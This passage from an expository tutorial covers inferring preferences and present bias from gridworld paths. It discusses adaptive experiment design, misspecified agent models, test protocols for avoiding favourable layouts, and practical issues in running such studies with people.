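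The first rule can end a session too early, because a trial that is expected to reveal little on its own may reveal a lot in combination with later ones. For example, the fork scores zero if the observer scores maps only by what they reveal about bias. But if there is no noise and the observer makes the preferred end point the goal, knowing the fork's result raises the temptation map's score from 0.58 bits to 1.58. The second rule can fail to end a session at all, because the uncertainty never reaches the threshold if no available layout separates two remaining types.

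An observer can combine these stopping rules by giving an answer when one type's probability reaches, say, 95 per cent. The observer stops without an answer if no pair of further layouts would gain more than ε or the planned number of walks runs out. In the two-map example, the naive V-lover is at 85 per cent after the second walk, so the observer would show the temptation map again. If the starting probabilities and the list of types are right, answers given at 95 per cent are correct about 95 per cent of the time, whenever the sessions end.

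Gautheron and colleagues tried the first rule on 200 people who answered trivia questions about the solar system. The program estimated each person's knowledge and the difficulty of the questions at the same time, and stopped when the best remaining question was expected to give less than 0.04 nats (0.06 bits) of information. People answered 9.9 of the 15 questions on average. To measure how much information was lost by stopping early, the researchers replayed the procedure on data from people who had answered all 15. It used 37 per cent fewer questions and kept 96 per cent of the information, which was more than the same number of randomly chosen questions gave.

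The first participants had to answer almost every question because the program did not yet have estimates of how hard the questions were. In a layout study that estimates typical values of k and α from earlier walkers, the first walkers would likewise need longer sessions or yield less certain results.

### When the list of types is wrong

An unlucky walk does little lasting damage, because the true type keeps some probability and later walks can raise it again. Leaving the true type off the observer's list is much more dangerous. Suppose the list contains only the consistent V-lover and the consistent D-lover. A naive V-lover goes to V on the fork, and the observer becomes practically certain that the walker is a consistent V-lover. Every map now has an expected gain close to zero, so the loop stops before the observer shows the temptation map, where the walker could have revealed the bias.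 In longer experiments, the observer may keep choosing maps that measure the wrong model's parameters more and more precisely.

Aushev and colleagues warn that an observer who collects data only from the most informative designs may become overconfident. They want a human expert to check that the experiment has explored enough of the design space. A simpler safeguard is to reserve some walks for layouts drawn at random before the session begins. In this example, a walk on a layout drawn at random from the fork, the worked layout and the two temptation maps would show the naive walker stopping at D2 about a third of the time, and five such walks would show it at least once in 88 per cent of sessions. Random layouts are less efficient when the list of types is right. With all six types on the list, a random second map yields about 0.49 bits after the fork, half as much as the best one. The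 number of walks to reserve is a matter of judgement, but one in five would be a reasonable start.

The observer also has to check how probable the observed walks are under each type, as well as the types' relative probabilities. If the naive V-lover goes to V on the fork and then stops at D2 on the temptation map, an observer using the two-type list still assigns the consistent V-lover a probability of 97 per cent. But that type had a chance of less than one in 10¹⁵ of taking those two paths, and the D-lover's chance was smaller still. When every type on the list makes the observed walks this improbable, the observer needs a new type before choosing another layout. *auto-psych* (2026) automates this step in experiments with 40 online participants per round. A program compares statistics of the real data with simulations from the current models, and where they disagree, an automated "theorist"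 proposes a new mechanism and adds it to the list as another program.

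## Checking whether a method's success depends on the chosen layouts

Researchers who propose a way to infer values and biases from paths usually demonstrate it on a map they drew themselves. A success there shows that the method can work, but it provides very little evidence about how often the method would work on maps, rewards and agents that nobody chose for the demonstration.

The inequalities for the worked layout showed that, with k = 1 and no noise, the four agents take four different paths only if V/D is between 2 and 2.5. We assume that V/D is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 4.

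| V/D | Share of cases | What the two biased agents do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.67 | 22% | Both go to D1, like the D-lover |
| 1.67 to 2 | 11% | The naive agent stops at D2, and the sophisticated agent goes to D1 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 17% | The naive agent stops at D2, and the sophisticated agent takes the detour |
| 2.5 to 4 | 50% | Both walk straight to V, like the V-lover |

All four types separate in only one sixth of cases. An author who draws the map and also sets V at 9 and D at 4 reports only the cases where they separate. If k is also uncertain, and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2, all four types separate in 15 per cent of cases.

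An author may choose a favourable layout without intending to mislead anyone. Someone who tries random values of V/D until the demonstration works has an 84 per cent chance of finding a suitable one within ten tries, and may think of the failures as debugging. Chance alone can also make a method look better on some layouts than others. Suppose a method names the right agent 60 per cent of the time on every layout, and its author tests it with ten walks on each of 20 layouts. There is a 61 per cent chance that the method will get nine or more walks right on at least one layout, and the author may well choose that layout for the paper.

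When layouts are drawn at random, a reader can calculate how much luck might have contributed to a method's success. If a method succeeds on all of three random layouts, its true success rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it succeeds on all of 20, that lower limit rises to 86 per cent. A reader can't calculate such a limit from successes on chosen layouts, however many there are.

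### What the restaurant experiments tested

The restaurant map is a chosen layout, and Evans and colleagues evaluated their model on it by comparing its inferences with people's. In their first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and saw two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the Cafe. They rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's path on a scale from 1 to 3. For both paths, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved temptation. The earlier episodes had already made the main rival explanation, a plain preference for donuts, much less plausible.

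The second experiment gave no such help. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of Alice's path and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's, and the researchers compared these with the model's scores for four properties of the walker. For each path, the model and the people agreed on the three highest-scoring properties. With only four properties, this means they agreed on which came last, and two random rankings would agree on that one time in four.

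In this experiment, false beliefs and preferences scored above temptation because temptation requires a narrow range of utilities. That range on the restaurant map corresponds to the band from 2 to 2.5 on the worked layout. So Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would often behave differently, but they don't report how often.

The third experiment used the walker who eats donuts twice and visits the Cafe once. Of the 50 people who saw these episodes, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the Cafe. That is close to the model's probability of 0.59, but there are several reasons not to read much into it:

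- Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points for the 54 per cent and call it a 95 per cent interval. For 50 people, 7 points is one standard error, so the interval should be about 14 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with an even split.
- The model's figure is a degree of belief, while the other is a count of people. If all 50 people had shared the model's beliefs exactly and had each given the more probable answer, 100 per cent would have chosen the Cafe.
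- The model's figure also depends on its prior. It rises above 0.59 if the prior gives less weight to very noisy walkers.

More importantly, a model's agreement with people doesn't show that it can recover a walker's true preferences. The participants judged paths that the researchers had drawn, so there were no real preferences to check their judgments against. If people hold a mistaken theory of temptation, a model with the same mistake will agree with them perfectly.

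In the paper's defence, Evans and colleagues set out to show that such inferences are possible and that people make them too, and a few well-chosen cases are enough for that. An observer who only counted meals would conclude that the walker in the third experiment preferred donuts, but 27 of the 50 people did not conclude this. Evans and colleagues also say they assume that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings, and that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for later work. The paper is good evidence that a model of temptation can change an inference about preferences, but it doesn't show how reliable such inferences are.

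### Random grids and a mixed result

Shah and colleagues generated their maps at random instead of picking them by hand. Each map was a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a positive or negative reward. The agent had to be able to reach all seven, and at least half of the grid had to be open. The demonstrators were a consistent agent and five biased ones (naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), each simulated both with and without softmax noise. Because the researchers had simulated the demonstrators, they knew the true rewards.

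Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers computed the best policy for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned. Four of the methods used a neural network as the planner. Two of these trained the network to imitate a fixed kind of agent, and the other two learned the demonstrator's own way of planning. The fifth method used an exact planner and treated every demonstrator as close to optimal. The table averages the published scores over the six demonstrators of each kind.

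| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes a softmax agent | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner from grids with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learns planner and rewards together | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes a near-optimal agent | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average across all twelve demonstrators. But when demonstrators made no random mistakes, it did no better than assuming they were optimal. When they made mistakes, learning from known rewards beat the softmax assumption by about 8 points. Almost all of this gain came from the naive and sophisticated agents, for whom the score rose from about 76 to about 99 per cent.

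Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network is much larger than the benefit of learning. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 per cent. That loss of about 11 points is only slightly larger than the same network's 10-point advantage over the softmax assumption, averaged over all the demonstrators. The conclusion is stronger for demonstrators without noise, because with noise the exact planner, which did not properly allow for mistakes, did much worse than the networks that learned.

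Random grids avoid favourable selection, but many may not provoke the biases at all. Shah and colleagues don't report how often a bias changed a demonstrator's behaviour. The exact planner's scores provide a hint, because it ignored every bias. It earned 96.1 per cent of the maximum with the naive agent and 96.7 per cent with the sophisticated one, only about 2 points less than with the optimal agent. With the short-sighted agent it earned 87.5 per cent. Either hyperbolic discounting seldom changed what the agents did, or the changes seldom hid which square was best. Rohin Shah told Filan in a podcast interview that success on these grids depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. An observer can often do that without understanding the bias.

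The same study also shows why predicting behaviour on new maps is not enough. Shah and colleagues kept the rewards the same, moved the walls, and checked how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves. The best predictor, a network that learned planner and rewards together without first learning to imitate optimal behaviour, predicted 69 per cent of moves on average, but acting on its inferred rewards earned only about 3 per cent of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 24 per cent of moves, and acting on its inferred rewards earned 72 per cent. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores, but the better predictor still inferred much worse rewards. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward.

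### How the damage from a wrong model depends on the map

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied what happens when an observer uses the wrong model of a demonstrator. They used three grids of 8 by 4 squares that differed in the position of a "waypoint". An agent that reaches the waypoint collects a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, while the goal is worth 3 but lies further away, past lava that traps the agent. Every move has a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. The observer knows everything except the value of the goal, and assumes that the demonstrator is a softmax agent with correct beliefs.

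In one set of runs, the demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. An observer who assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct will therefore tend to overestimate the goal's value. In another set, the demonstrator was myopic, with a discount factor that was too low, and strongly preferred the waypoint. Hong and colleagues calculated how often the demonstrator would visit each square rather than estimating this from sampled walks, so none of the errors came from a shortage of data.

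Reward error varied by grid. With false beliefs about slipping, both the reward error and the gap between the demonstrator's real behaviour and the observer's model of it grew fastest on the grid that Hong and colleagues call A. They therefore consider this gap a better guide to the reward error than the strength of the false belief. For both biases, small gaps in behaviour generally led to small reward errors on all three grids. Three grids are enough to show that the waypoint's location matters, but not to estimate how often a large error would occur.

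They also prove a limit on the error. If θ is the true value of the goal and θ̂ is the observer's estimate, then under certain conditions

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] ≤ (2/c) · D.

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real choices and the observer's model of them, over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Both depend on the layout. On a map where the agent would take the same path for almost any value of the goal, c is close to zero and the limit allows a very large error.

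A small D on one layout is weak evidence of a small D on another. Suppose an observer who assumes that everyone is consistent watches a naive agent on the version of the worked layout where D2 is three steps from J. With V at 9 and D at 4, the agent walks to V as predicted, and the observer's model seems perfect. If the designer moves D2 back beside J, the same agent stops at D2 and the model fails.

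The proof also requires, roughly, that an action that becomes less attractive as the reward rises must not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. The worked layout violates this condition. With D worth 4 and the routes' noiseless values used as before, a sophisticated agent with k = 1 and α = 10 goes north from the start 26 per cent of the time if V is worth 5, 10 per cent if V is worth 9 and 85 per cent if V is worth 11. Raising V first makes the detour more attractive, and then makes the agent confident that it can walk past D2. A walk north therefore fits a low or high value of V better than the values in between. Hong and colleagues give a similar small navigation example, although they found that many natural biases still satisfied the condition.

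Hong and colleagues prove that without such a condition, an arbitrarily small error in the model of an agent with a continuous range of actions can lead to a very wrong reward. Their proof constructs a demonstrator that departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

The layout also mattered with real people. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. This happened mainly on the two layouts where the pad was off-centre, so a study that used only the central pad could have missed most of the bias. The observer made smaller errors about the pad's location when its model matched the imitated play more closely.

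### Why optimised layouts can mislead too

A computer search selects favourable layouts even more effectively than a person does, so letting it pick the map instead of the author doesn't solve the problem. The expected information gain it calculates is also only a forecast, which assumes that the search's list of agents and its prior are right.

The prior alone can greatly change a layout's score. The worked layout gives 2 bits without noise when V is worth 9 and D is worth 4. If V/D is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4, the average is 1.02 bits, even for an observer who learns the ratio before each walk. A narrower prior also made one of Yang and colleagues' learned games less accurate. A designer should therefore score the final layout again under several priors that the search did not use.

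An agent missing from the list is harder to guard against. The next table shows three such agents on the worked layout and what an observer would conclude from one walk if the list contained only the original four types with α = 10.

| True agent | Path | Type named | What the observer gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-lover who plans only five steps ahead | D1 | D-lover, 74% | Which end point the agent values more |
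| D-lover who doesn't know about D1 | D2 | Naive, 85% | Which end point the agent values more |
| Hyperbolic agent with V at 9 and D at 4, whose k is 0.5 but who believes it is 1 | V by the detour | Sophisticated, 78% | Whether the agent would really stop at D2 |

In the second case, the observer is 96 per cent sure that the agent prefers V, but the agent actually prefers D. A plain fork with both end points in view would have shown the preference correctly. The temptation in the worked layout makes it informative about the listed biases, but also lets an unlisted false belief look like one of them.

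The usual list also leaves out agents that learn. Giles and Chan (2020) note in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that standard methods tend to assume the demonstrator's behaviour does not change over time. Suppose a walker stops at D2 on the first walk, regrets it, and takes the detour on the next five. An observer with the same list would be about 99 per cent sure that the walker had been sophisticated all along, and would attribute the first stop to noise. This conclusion describes the walker's present behaviour well but misses that the walker learned.

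### A test protocol

An author can avoid most of these problems by following a fixed procedure and publishing all of its results.

1. State the distribution from which the layouts, rewards, discount parameters and noise levels come, and publish the program and random seed that draw them.
2. Fix the layouts, the analysis and the measure of success before seeing any results.
3. Calculate how much each layout can reveal about bias, and report the share that reveal almost nothing.
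4. Simulate every hypothesis on every layout and publish the full model recovery table.
5. Keep some layouts out of all training and tuning.
6. Include agents that match none of the hypotheses.
7. Run a noisy-rational baseline on the same walks.

No distribution of layouts is neutral. Scattering walls at random produces many maps with no temptation near a route, while a generator that always puts one there will exaggerate how often biases appear. The author should choose a distribution that resembles the intended use and explain the choice. They can also include hand-made and optimised layouts, but should report them separately.

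A layout can reasonably be called uninformative if it gives less than 0.1 bits of information about the bias. After one walk on such a layout, no observer can tell which of two equally likely planners produced it more than 68 per cent of the time. The worked layout with D2 out of reach is uninformative by this measure, since it scored 0.07 bits. A method shouldn't be penalised for failing on a layout where every method must fail, so the author should report its accuracy both on all layouts and on those above the cut-off.

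A **model recovery** test simulates walks from each hypothesis in turn and records which hypothesis the method selects. The table below gives the results for the worked layout with k = 1, no noise and V/D anywhere from 1 to 4. The observer knows the range of V/D but not its actual value. Each row sums to 100 per cent.

| True type | Named V-lover | Named D-lover | Named naive | Named sophisticated |
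|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-lover | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| D-lover | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Naive | 50% | 22% | 28% | 0% |
| Sophisticated | 50% | 33% | 0% | 17% |

The observer names the right type 59 per cent of the time on average. No method could do better from one walk, so a new method that reached 57 per cent here would be close to the best possible. The observer's accuracy also differs greatly between types, as it recognises nearly every consistent agent but misses most of the biased ones.

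Readers should also read down each column of the table, because a user of the method sees the verdict but not the agent's true type. In this example, a verdict of "naive" or "sophisticated" is always right. If the four types are equally common, a verdict of "V-lover" is right only 48 per cent of the time, because half of the naive agents and half of the sophisticated ones also receive it. Estimating the table from 100 simulated walks per type gives each entry a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

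The author should hold out whole layouts, because new paths through a layout used in training don't test whether the method works on other layouts. Mirror images and other equivalent layouts have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set. The test should check the inferred rewards and biases as well as the predicted moves, since the method that predicted moves best in Shah and colleagues' work inferred almost useless rewards.

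The noisy-rational baseline is the consistent softmax agent. The author should estimate its α from the data, because a badly chosen value makes any rival look good. Shah told Filan that he had come to see this model as a fairly reasonable default, since it gives every action some probability and better actions more. A more complicated model should have to outperform it on the same walks.

The next table shows an illustrative report, with results calculated exactly for the four agents with k = 1 and no noise. "Six layouts" means the worked layout and the five altered versions from the section on placing goals and routes, all equally likely. A real study would draw many more layouts. A case is uninformative if the V-lover, the naive agent and the sophisticated agent all take the same path.

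| Test | Uninformative cases | Right type named | Preferred end point named | Preferred end point named by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked layout, V = 9 and D = 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Worked layout, V/D from 1 to 4 | 58% | 59% | 84% | 77% |
| Six layouts, V/D from 1 to 4 | 65% | 53% | 82% | 79% |
| Worked layout, the three unlisted agents | n/a | n/a | 33% | 67% |

An author who published only the first row could claim a 25-point lead over the baseline in naming the preferred end point. The lead falls to 7 points when the rewards vary, and to between 3 and 4 when the layout varies too. The baseline's scores also need careful interpretation, because three of the four agents prefer V, so an observer who always answered "V" would be right 75 per cent of the time.

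On the unlisted agents, the baseline does better than the method that models bias. Both methods are wrong about the agent who plans only five steps ahead and right about the one who overestimates its own bias. They differ on the D-lover who doesn't know about D1. The baseline correctly takes the stop at D2 as a preference for D, while the other method explains it as a lapse by someone who prefers V. Three agents are too few for a general conclusion, and an author could easily pick three that favour either method. The unlisted agents should therefore also come from a distribution the author fixes in advance.

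## Running the layouts with people

A simulated discounter values a reward less the more steps away it is, because its program counts steps as delay. A person at a computer can cross nine cells in a few seconds, so a map that reliably produces a biased choice in the simulation may not tempt people at all.

The discount parameter k applies to a unit of time, so its value per step depends on how long a step takes. The person who chose between $100 and $110 in the first section had k = 1 per day, which is about 0.000006 per step if a step takes half a second. When this person reaches J on the worked layout, the four steps to V reduce its value of 9 by only 0.0002, so the person walks on. With V at 9 and D at 4, a stop at D2 requires k to be above 0.71 per step, so each step would have to last more than 17 hours. No other choice of rewards produces all four paths unless k is above 1/3 per step,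 which for this person means more than eight hours per step. People may discount seconds more steeply than days, but a stop at D2 with half-second steps would require a rate over 100,000 times as steep.

Points cause a further problem if the experimenter converts them into money at the end of the session. The money from V and D then arrives at the same time, so discounting can't reverse anyone's preference. V and D still differ in how soon the participant can finish, so someone who finds walking tedious may stop early just to save steps.

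The worked layout partly guards against this. At J, a consistent walker benefits from stopping at D2 only if each step costs more than 1.67 points. But a walker with a fixed cost above 1.25 points per step would have gone to D1 at the start.

### Making the delay and the temptation real

The experimenter can make people wait at every cell. At 30 seconds per step, the short route to V takes four and a half minutes, and six episodes of average length take about 23 minutes. Waiting tempts people only if they receive something they can enjoy on arrival, such as a snack or a video. Even then, with V at 9 and D at 4, a person would stop at D2 only if a one-minute delay reduced a reward to 41 per cent of its value or less. People may also stop early because waiting is boring. Making every episode equally long removes this incentive, because a person who stops at D2 still has to wait for the next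 episode.

Effort is easier to impose online. If every step takes 30 key presses, the participant experiences the cost immediately, as in Kleinberg and Oren's model. But people get tired, and fatigue can look like temptation. Suppose a walker doesn't discount at all and expects each step to cost 1 point. V by the short route is worth 9 − 9 = 0 and D1 is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so the walker goes north. If tiredness has raised the cost to 2 points by the time the walker reaches J, V is worth 1 and D2 is worth 2, so the walker stops at D2, just as a naive discounter would. Starting another episode at J with a rested walker separates the two explanations, because a walker who doesn't discount will continue to V, while a discounter with k = 1 will still stop at D2.

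The third option, immediate consumption, comes closest to Alice's donut. The participant eats the snack or watches the video on reaching the end point. But the worked layout needs V/D to fall within a narrow range, and people's tastes differ. Appetite also changes during a session. If eating one donut lowers the value of the next from 4 to 3, a discounter with k = 1 who stopped at D2 in the first episode will walk past it in the second, and may seem to have learned self-control.

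Early experiences can have lasting effects too. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who were thirstier when they first tried a drink wanted it more later. In another, people were less willing to repeat a task if its difficulty had surprised them. The experimenter should therefore let participants try the rewards and the effort before the first episode, and ask them to rate the rewards again at the end.

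### Evidence that optimised designs work with people

Some of the best evidence comes from Valentin and colleagues, who used bandit tasks instead of grids. In a bandit task, a person chooses repeatedly among several options, each with its own unknown probability of giving a reward. Their participants had three options and made 30 choices in each block.

The researchers wanted to know which of three models best described each person:

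- The win-stay model tends to repeat a choice that has just paid out. After a loss it may switch, favouring options that are more likely to be the best.
- The sticky model usually picks the option that has paid best and sometimes explores at random. It also has a separate tendency to repeat or avoid its last choice.
- The latent-state model moves between a hidden exploring state and a hidden exploiting state, depending on its previous state and whether it has just won.

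The computer search could change only the payout probabilities. It chose 0, 0 and 0.6 for one block and 1, 1 and 0 for the other to distinguish the models. Researchers normally use less extreme values. For comparison, Valentin and colleagues drew ten designs from a distribution that favours moderate probabilities, following a well-known experiment with 451 participants.

The block with two certain winners shows why extreme probabilities help. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2021) gives the sticky model's probability of repeating the last choice as φ + (1 − φ)/m, where φ is stickiness and m is the number of options that look equally good. With two certain winners, a person with φ = 0.5 repeats the last choice 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if φ = 0. With middling probabilities, wins and losses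 keep changing which option looks best, which hides this tendency.

In simulations, the optimised designs recovered the correct model considerably more often than common designs and estimated parameters better. Valentin and colleagues then recruited 326 people online and randomly assigned them to optimised or common designs. The first two blocks identified the best model for each person. People in the optimised group then played three more blocks designed to estimate that model's parameters. The optimised designs generally left less uncertainty about the model and its parameters.

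| Model assigned | Optimised designs (166 people) | Common designs (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | 37% | 36% |
| Sticky | 45% | 14% |
| Latent-state | 18% | 51% |

Less uncertainty doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because nobody knows which model truly describes a person. The table gives reason to doubt them. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same mix of strategies, so if each person kept to one of the three strategies throughout, the error rates of the two sets of designs must total at least about 33 percentage points, apart from chance differences between the groups. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may instead adopt different strategies when rewards are reliable.

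The comparison of parameter estimates has a further weakness. The 75 people labelled "sticky" using the optimised designs are compared with 22 labelled "sticky" using the common designs, and random assignment no longer guarantees that these groups are alike.

The study shows that optimised designs can give clearer answers with people but may also influence the behaviour they measure. A search over grid layouts might choose a map so unusual that people treat it as a puzzle. Valentin and colleagues recommend restricting the search or using several different kinds of high-scoring designs. A layout study could use two or three maps that expose the same bias with different walls and rewards, and check whether they all lead to the same conclusion about each person.

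### Players' own goals and learning

Inferences from a player's moves, as in Rafferty and colleagues' game-design method, can be wrong if the player wants something other than the rewards in the model.

Curiosity is a likely example. Suppose a participant tries every route on the worked layout once, just to see what happens: the short route, the detour, the path to D1 and the path to D2. An observer who considers only the original four types, with α = 10, would be about 79 per cent sure that this person is naive, because no other type has a reasonable chance of ending up in so many places.

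The observer can add a walker who gets a bonus for each untried route, and estimate its size along with the other parameters. The bonus disappears once the walker has tried every route, so repeating the layout separates curiosity from a persistent bias. Letting people explore the map before their choices count also reduces the effect of curiosity, though it lets them learn about their own behaviour before the experiment begins. Other participants may want to finish quickly or please the experimenter. Asking participants afterwards what they were trying to do may suggest further hypotheses.

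People may also change how they plan. In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) studied planning with Mouselab-MDP, the clicking task described earlier. One participant began by checking two nearby locations before choosing a path, but by the last trial was checking three possible final destinations instead. An observer who assumed one fixed planning horizon would have been wrong about at least one of those trials.

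Jain and colleagues infer which of 79 strategies a person used on each trial, and allow for mistakes and for trials on which the person follows no known strategy. On a grid, the observer could similarly assume that a naive walker has a small probability of becoming sophisticated between episodes, and infer when the change happened. This requires more data than estimating one type for the whole session, so the experimenter should simulate walkers that change type before adding such changes to the model.

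### When a detour only looks sophisticated

A walker who keeps stopping at D2 may draw the wrong conclusion about why he stops. Heidhues and colleagues model a person who underestimates his present bias and never corrects the mistake. He remembers what he did but not all his reasons, so he explains his behaviour by changing some other belief. A smoker who smokes more than he planned may decide that smoking helps him concentrate. Eventually the new belief fits his past behaviour so well that he also predicts his future behaviour correctly. Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication" and argue that it can make any test that only checks people's predictions about themselves misleading.

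Their model doesn't include choices that restrict a later self, such as the detour, but the argument extends to the temptation map, which is the worked layout without D1. Suppose a walker values V at 9 and D at 4, and has k = 1 but believes it is 0.4. He expects to walk past D2 because at J, with k = 0.4, V is worth 9/2.6 = 3.46 and D2 is worth 4/1.4 = 2.86. He goes north but stops at D2, because his real k is 1.

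After several such walks, he decides that he likes donuts more than he thought, and raises his estimate of D to 5. D2 is then worth 5/1.4 = 3.57 at J, which explains why he keeps stopping there. Now that he expects to stop, going north is worth 5/7 = 0.71 to him at the start, while the detour is worth 9/12 = 0.75. He takes the detour, as a sophisticated walker does. The detour shows that he expects to stop at D2, but he thinks he would stop because he likes donuts so much.

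The experimenter can tell the two walkers apart by keeping the same walls and replacing the donut with another treat that the walker rated just as highly before the first episode. A sophisticated walker knows that nearby rewards tempt her, so she takes the detour straight away. The other walker has only changed his mind about donuts. He values the new treat at 4 and goes north expecting to walk past it, but stops. The first walk with the new treat is the most informative, because he may soon decide he loves this treat too.

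Changing the incentives can also distinguish the two walkers. If the experimenter raises V from 9 to 9.5 and keeps the donut, the apparently sophisticated walker expects the increase to get him past D2, so he goes north but then stops. The sophisticated walker still takes the detour. The experimenter must know the rewards precisely, because the test works only when V is between about 9.3 and 10.

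Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explicitly tested for apparent sophistication. They find indirect support in a study of payday-loan borrowers, who mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives. They note that people seem to become sophisticated quickly in some settings, but are quite naive in almost all experiments on less familiar choices. A gridworld is unfamiliar to most people, so an experimenter should expect few detours at first.

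### Instructions, order and attention

A map with a Donut Store beside the road to a Vegetarian Cafe makes the hypothesis easy to guess. Participants may then take a detour around the store to appear disciplined. Neutral names such as "red square" avoid this, but they may remove the temptation. The experimenter can keep the story and swap the roles for half the participants, so that the healthy food is nearby and the donut is the distant goal. If people avoid a nearby donut but not a nearby salad they like equally well, they are probably responding to the story.

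The experimenter can also vary the story and how much control participants have. *Investigating immersion and migration decisions for agent-based modelling* describes an experiment that gave participants migration decisions in one of four forms: an interactive story, a story without agency, agency without a story, or a plain survey. A layout study could compare restaurants with plain coloured squares, and let some people walk the route while others choose it from a list. Choosing from a list at the start commits the person to a route, so a naive discounter should pick the route to V from the list but stop at D2 when walking.

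The order of the layouts matters because a person can face the temptation for the first time only once. Valentin and colleagues randomised the order of their blocks, but none of their models allowed people to carry knowledge from one block to the next. Someone who has found an option that always gives a reward may look for a similar one in the next block. On a grid, a person who has just walked past an empty side street may ignore the next one, even if it contains D2.

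The adaptive loop can't fully randomize the order of layouts, because each layout depends on the last walk. Valentin and colleagues also warn that participants may notice an experiment adapting to them and change their behaviour. The experimenter can assign some people to a fixed set of layouts in random order and check whether their results match those from the adaptive sessions.

A participant may also walk to D1 because they never noticed V. The clicking method of Jain and colleagues can reveal this. The experimenter hides the reward at each end point until the participant clicks on it, and adds a hypothesis in which people plan using only the rewards they have seen. If someone goes to D1 without uncovering V, the walk is little evidence that they prefer D. Jain and colleagues charged a fee for each click, but a layout study should make clicks free, so that saving money doesn't look like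 inattention. They also caution that observing people this way may disturb their normal decision-making. A hidden donut may be less tempting than a visible one, so some participants should see the map uncovered.

### How many people and how many episodes

*Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* (Schreiber, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) explains how to choose a study's size by simulation. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses, with unknown parameters averaged out. The experimenter simulates a complete study many times and calculates the Bayes factor each time. The results show how often a study of that size would give strong evidence for the right hypothesis, strong evidence for the wrong one, or neither.

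Suppose we want to tell whether a person is naive or sophisticated, and they walk the temptation map repeatedly without learning. With k = 1, α = 10 and the usual rewards, a naive walker goes north 82 per cent of the time and a sophisticated one 14 per cent. Each walk north multiplies the odds in favour of "naive" by 5.7, and each detour divides them by 4.7. In the table, we count a factor of 10 as strong evidence and assume that the walker is naive.

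| Episodes | Strong evidence for "naive" | Neither | Strong evidence for "sophisticated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 1% |
| 4 | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| 6 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

Adding a third episode lowers the chance of strong evidence, because two walks north and one detour give a factor of only 6.9. The assumed noise matters even more. If α is 5 instead of 10, six episodes give strong evidence for "naive" only 38 per cent of the time. The experimenter should therefore estimate α in a pilot study before fixing the number of episodes.

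The number of participants depends on a different question, such as whether people stop at D2 more often than mistakes alone would explain. Suppose each participant walks once and mistakes cause a stop 5 per cent of the time. Under the rival hypothesis, every stopping rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

| Participants | Strong evidence of temptation, if 20% really stop | Strong evidence for mistakes alone, if 5% really stop |
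|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 0% |
| 40 | 56% | 55% |
| 80 | 90% | 70% |

Twenty people can't provide strong evidence that there is no temptation, whatever they do. If the 5 per cent figure has to be estimated from a control layout, the study will need more people because the estimate will be uncertain.

Running more episodes per person doesn't replace recruiting more people. If 20 people walk four times each and everyone always repeats their first choice, the 80 walks contain no more information about the population than each person's first walk. The chance of strong evidence remains 37 per cent, and an analysis that treated the 80 walks as if they came from 80 different people would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. The simulation should therefore draw each person's preferences once and keep them for all their episodes.

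A larger sample isn't always enough to detect a difference between groups. Schreiber and colleagues simulated studies comparing how randomly two groups explored in a bandit task. Some designs had a low chance of detecting the difference and a high risk of error, even when the groups and the difference between them were large. Each game had six free choices, but the analysis recorded only the total number of unpleasant outcomes. Before recruiting more people, an experimenter who gets a similar result on a grid should check whether the analysis uses the whole trajectory, then look for a better layout.
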